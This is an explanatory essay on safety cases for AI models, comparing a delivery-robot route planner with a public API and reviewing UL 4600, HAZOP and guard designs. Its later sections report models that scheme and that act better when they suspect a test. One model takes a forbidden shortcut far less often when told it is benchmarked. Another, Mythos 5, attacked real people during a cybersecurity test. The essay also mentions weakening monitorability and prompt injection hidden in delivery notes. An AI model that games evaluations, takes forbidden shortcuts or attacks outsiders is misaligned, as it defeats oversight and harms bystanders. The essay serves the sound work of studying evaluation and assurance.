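Developers may also find it harder to catch bad behaviour in the activity they can see. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily monitors could catch AI agents doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, their work for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), they found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

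UL 4600 also leaves out three subjects that matter a lot for language models: whether human supervision works, most of information security, and the product's specific intended function. UL gives surface cleaning and fragile cargo delivery as examples of such functions, and suggests that other standards might cover them. These gaps are manageable for a driverless car. They are harder to manage for a chatbot, because the user is often the only person checking its answers, an attacker can reach the model just by typing, and the developer doesn't know what the intended function is.

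### One model in two settings

Suppose a company trains a model that plans routes for another firm's pavement delivery robot. The model also answers questions through a programming interface, which lets anyone with an account connect their own software to it.

| Setting | Hazard | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | The route crosses a busy road where there is no crossing | The robot firm, with a program that rejects such routes |
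| Delivery robot | The model's server stops responding, and the robot blocks a wheelchair user's way | The robot firm, by having the robot move to the edge of the pavement |
| Delivery robot | A customer hides instructions to the model in a delivery note | The robot firm, by limiting what text reaches the model; the model's developer, by training it to ignore such instructions |
| Programming interface | Someone asks for help breaking into a company's network | The model's developer, through safeguards and by closing accounts |
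| Programming interface | An app gives a patient wrong medical advice | Mostly the app's maker, who knows that patients use it; the model's developer can reduce errors in general |
| Programming interface | A program acts on the model's answers without anyone checking them | The program's owner; the model's developer may not know about it |
| Both | An update makes the model worse at a task that somebody relies on | The model's developer, by testing and announcing updates; each customer, by testing before switching |

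The robot firm can add to its part of the list by following the robot from the depot to the door and asking what could go wrong at each step. The hazards listed for the programming interface have no such order and are only the ones somebody has already thought of.

The robot firm can also check the model's work. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional software can often test the plans and schedules an AI system produces, and that if a plan passes a reliable test, it doesn't matter how the system produced it. Suppose 1 route in 1,000 is unsafe, and the checking program misses 1 unsafe route in 1,000. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the robot will follow an unsafe route on average once in a million trips.

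The model and the checker might not be independent. If both use the same map, and it shows a crossing that the city has removed, both will accept the route. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. The robot firm can look for shared maps because it knows how its own system fits together, but the model's developer would have to look for every shared weakness in every customer's product.

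### Passing hazards down to the product

McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two kinds of analysis. They call work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety and work on a product in its setting "downstream" safety. The model's developer would describe general ways the model goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes", and the product's maker would work out what each could mean in the product's setting.

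One such class is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A carmaker planning to use a model trained on French roads in Germany would ask whether German signs look different, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since smaller signs are harder to detect from a distance.

Engineers already use a similar method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through a system with a list of guidewords and ask how each could apply. A HAZOP of the delivery robot might go as follows.

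- **Omission:** the model leaves out a road closure.
- **Commission:** the model adds a stop that nobody asked for.
- **Too much:** the model plans a trip longer than the battery can manage.
- **Other than:** the model sends the robot to a street of the same name in another district.

The robot firm could do all this without knowing how the model works inside. But engineers can only identify a deviation if they know what the model is supposed to do, and a general-purpose model's job is less clear than a route planner's. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this and call the idea speculative at this stage. They also think the analysis would need to be automated, because engineers working by hand couldn't keep up with the number of applications or the pace of change.

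They would divide regulation in the same way. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency could judge a model that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to judge the same model's effect on elections. A national AI regulator could take on direct uses of the model and risks that cross industries. One of their examples of such a risk is that the booking systems for every kind of transport fail at once. Each operator might have shown that it could cope if its own system failed, but nobody would have considered what happens when passengers can't switch from trains to buses. This is a good reason to do some analysis of the model itself, even if every product has its own safety case.

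### Guarding the model instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that engineers assume the AI is unreliable and surround it with simpler systems they can verify. For self-driving cars, one version uses very small operating domains, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras could look further ahead and slow the car earlier. A detector would recognise which domain the car was in and choose the backup. It would have to be very reliable, but its task seems fairly simple.

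A company could try something similar with a language model by dividing its work into narrow tasks and checking each in its own way, such as sums with a calculator and routes with a map. But it would be hard to recognise which domain a request belongs to. A road sensor can help distinguish a highway from a traffic jam, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that when someone asks a model to rewrite a text, a guard may not be able to tell whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Models have improved a great deal since the pair revised their report in June 2025, but even a more capable model can't reliably work out the purpose of a request from words that either person might have typed.

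They conclude that general rules built into such guards can't provide assurance for a general-purpose model, though the rules might help people add controls for a particular application. They also point out that a narrow application can remove hazards. A medical advice service, for example, never needs to give instructions for making chemical weapons, so its maker can block them without making the service worse. Their approach therefore suits the delivery robot much better than the programming interface.

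### Arguing from what the model can do

Safety cases based on capability don't depend on how a model is used. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, that remains true whether it runs in a hospital or a delivery robot. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected violations to a member of staff. These conditions can partly substitute for an operational design domain (ODD) because the developer knows them before release.

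However, the approach only helps with harms that a model can't cause. Any model that can give useful medical advice can also give bad medical advice, so its developer couldn't argue that it is unable to recommend a wrong dose. The developer would have to ask how often it does so and who acts on the advice, and both depend on how the model is used.

McDermid and colleagues question how strong an argument from inability can be, even for catastrophic harms, when nobody fully understands the model. They also note that traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while attackers in tests of AI models have got past safeguards tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what an attacker can do next, which the AI companies' frameworks mostly leave out.

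Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a developer arguing at the level of the model. The section on high-stakes misbehaviour has eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It treats Anthropic's own use of the models separately from use by outsiders. This is sensible because a developer knows its own staff, tools and safeguards, so it could write something much closer to a traditional safety case for internal use.

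The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also attaches duties to the model. It offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to document their models and inform companies that build products on them. For the most capable models, they also agree to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They can do this without knowing every customer. A wrong dose from one clinic's app is too small and specific for that list, so someone else has to deal with it.

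### Criticism from safety science

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan accept that safety cases could help with frontier AI but think AI researchers have misunderstood them. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly proposed writing a safety case when a company is about to release a model, whereas engineers in established industries start one early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. With a late start, the argument becomes that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers do test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but they argue that the aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design.

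Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. Some AI safety cases count only catastrophes as hazards, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a slightly wrong goal that a model learned in training becomes a hazard only once it could cause harm on this scale, and who decides.

They suggest working through each hazard in order. For a model that might help someone make a chemical weapon, the steps could be:

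1. Find the source. The model learned about chemistry from its training data, and the developer can't remove every relevant passage.
2. Reduce the risk. The developer trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests.
3. Deal with what remains. Some requests will still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering.
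4. Record who accepts the rest. Training on people's judgements can make a model flatter its users, and a named person has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

This would make an AI safety case more thorough, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown uses. The paper's worked example starts from the goal that the system doesn't lead to a catastrophic impact, then covers dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour. Both hazards belong to the model rather than to any product, so a hospital using the model would still need its own analysis.

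Buhl and colleagues had already addressed some of this criticism. They used release as their main example, but they also suggested safety cases for decisions such as whether to begin training, and noted that some industries start safety cases before development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, but object that researchers haven't developed the idea.

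Safety engineers disagree about a proposal to have a team of critics write a "risk case" against the model, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case. This might reduce the confirmation bias that worries Leveson. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought the idea could have considerable merit, but Habli, writing with Feakins and Morgan in another paper, objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

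### When a model notices the test

Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, reduced how often a model schemed, or secretly pursued its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. These rates come from tests, so they describe the risk in use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a finding from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

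Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no dangerous behaviour. If every run is good evidence about ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and might have behaved better because of it, only the other 40 are good evidence, and the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

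That is close to the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done otherwise. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case the 960 runs are more informative than they look. But the tester needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and running more of the same tests won't show that.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the 34% rate by a factor of almost five. With the same change, the rate for the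 previous version, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the results come from one artificial task.

The opposite mistake also happens. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, so tests of these models are better at revealing hazards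 than at ruling them out.

A test of a car's stopping distance can mislead if the track is drier than the street, but an engineer can measure that difference, and the brakes do not work better because they are being tested. A language model may behave differently depending on whether it classifies its situation as a test or as real use.

### What evidence would help

Developers could measure that effect directly. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it's being tested. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the choices became safer, or by how much. A developer could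 run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, then compare both sets of results with records of ordinary use. If all three were close, product makers could learn much more from testing before release than they do now.

The larger dispute is whether a developer can list the important hazards without knowing the product. Researchers could test this by asking a model's developer to write and seal a hazard list before release. A year later, they would compare the list with the hazards that hospitals, robot firms and app makers had found in their own products, including any that had hurt somebody. An independent team would have to judge the matches, because an entry as vague as "the model gives wrong information" would match almost anything.

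If the list had anticipated most of the serious hazards in enough detail to act on, the case for a UL 4600-style standard for models would be much stronger. If most of them had come from the ward, the pavement or the way an app presented its answers, it would make more sense to require safety cases from the companies building the products, and to limit the model developer's part to dangerous capabilities, safeguards and known weaknesses.
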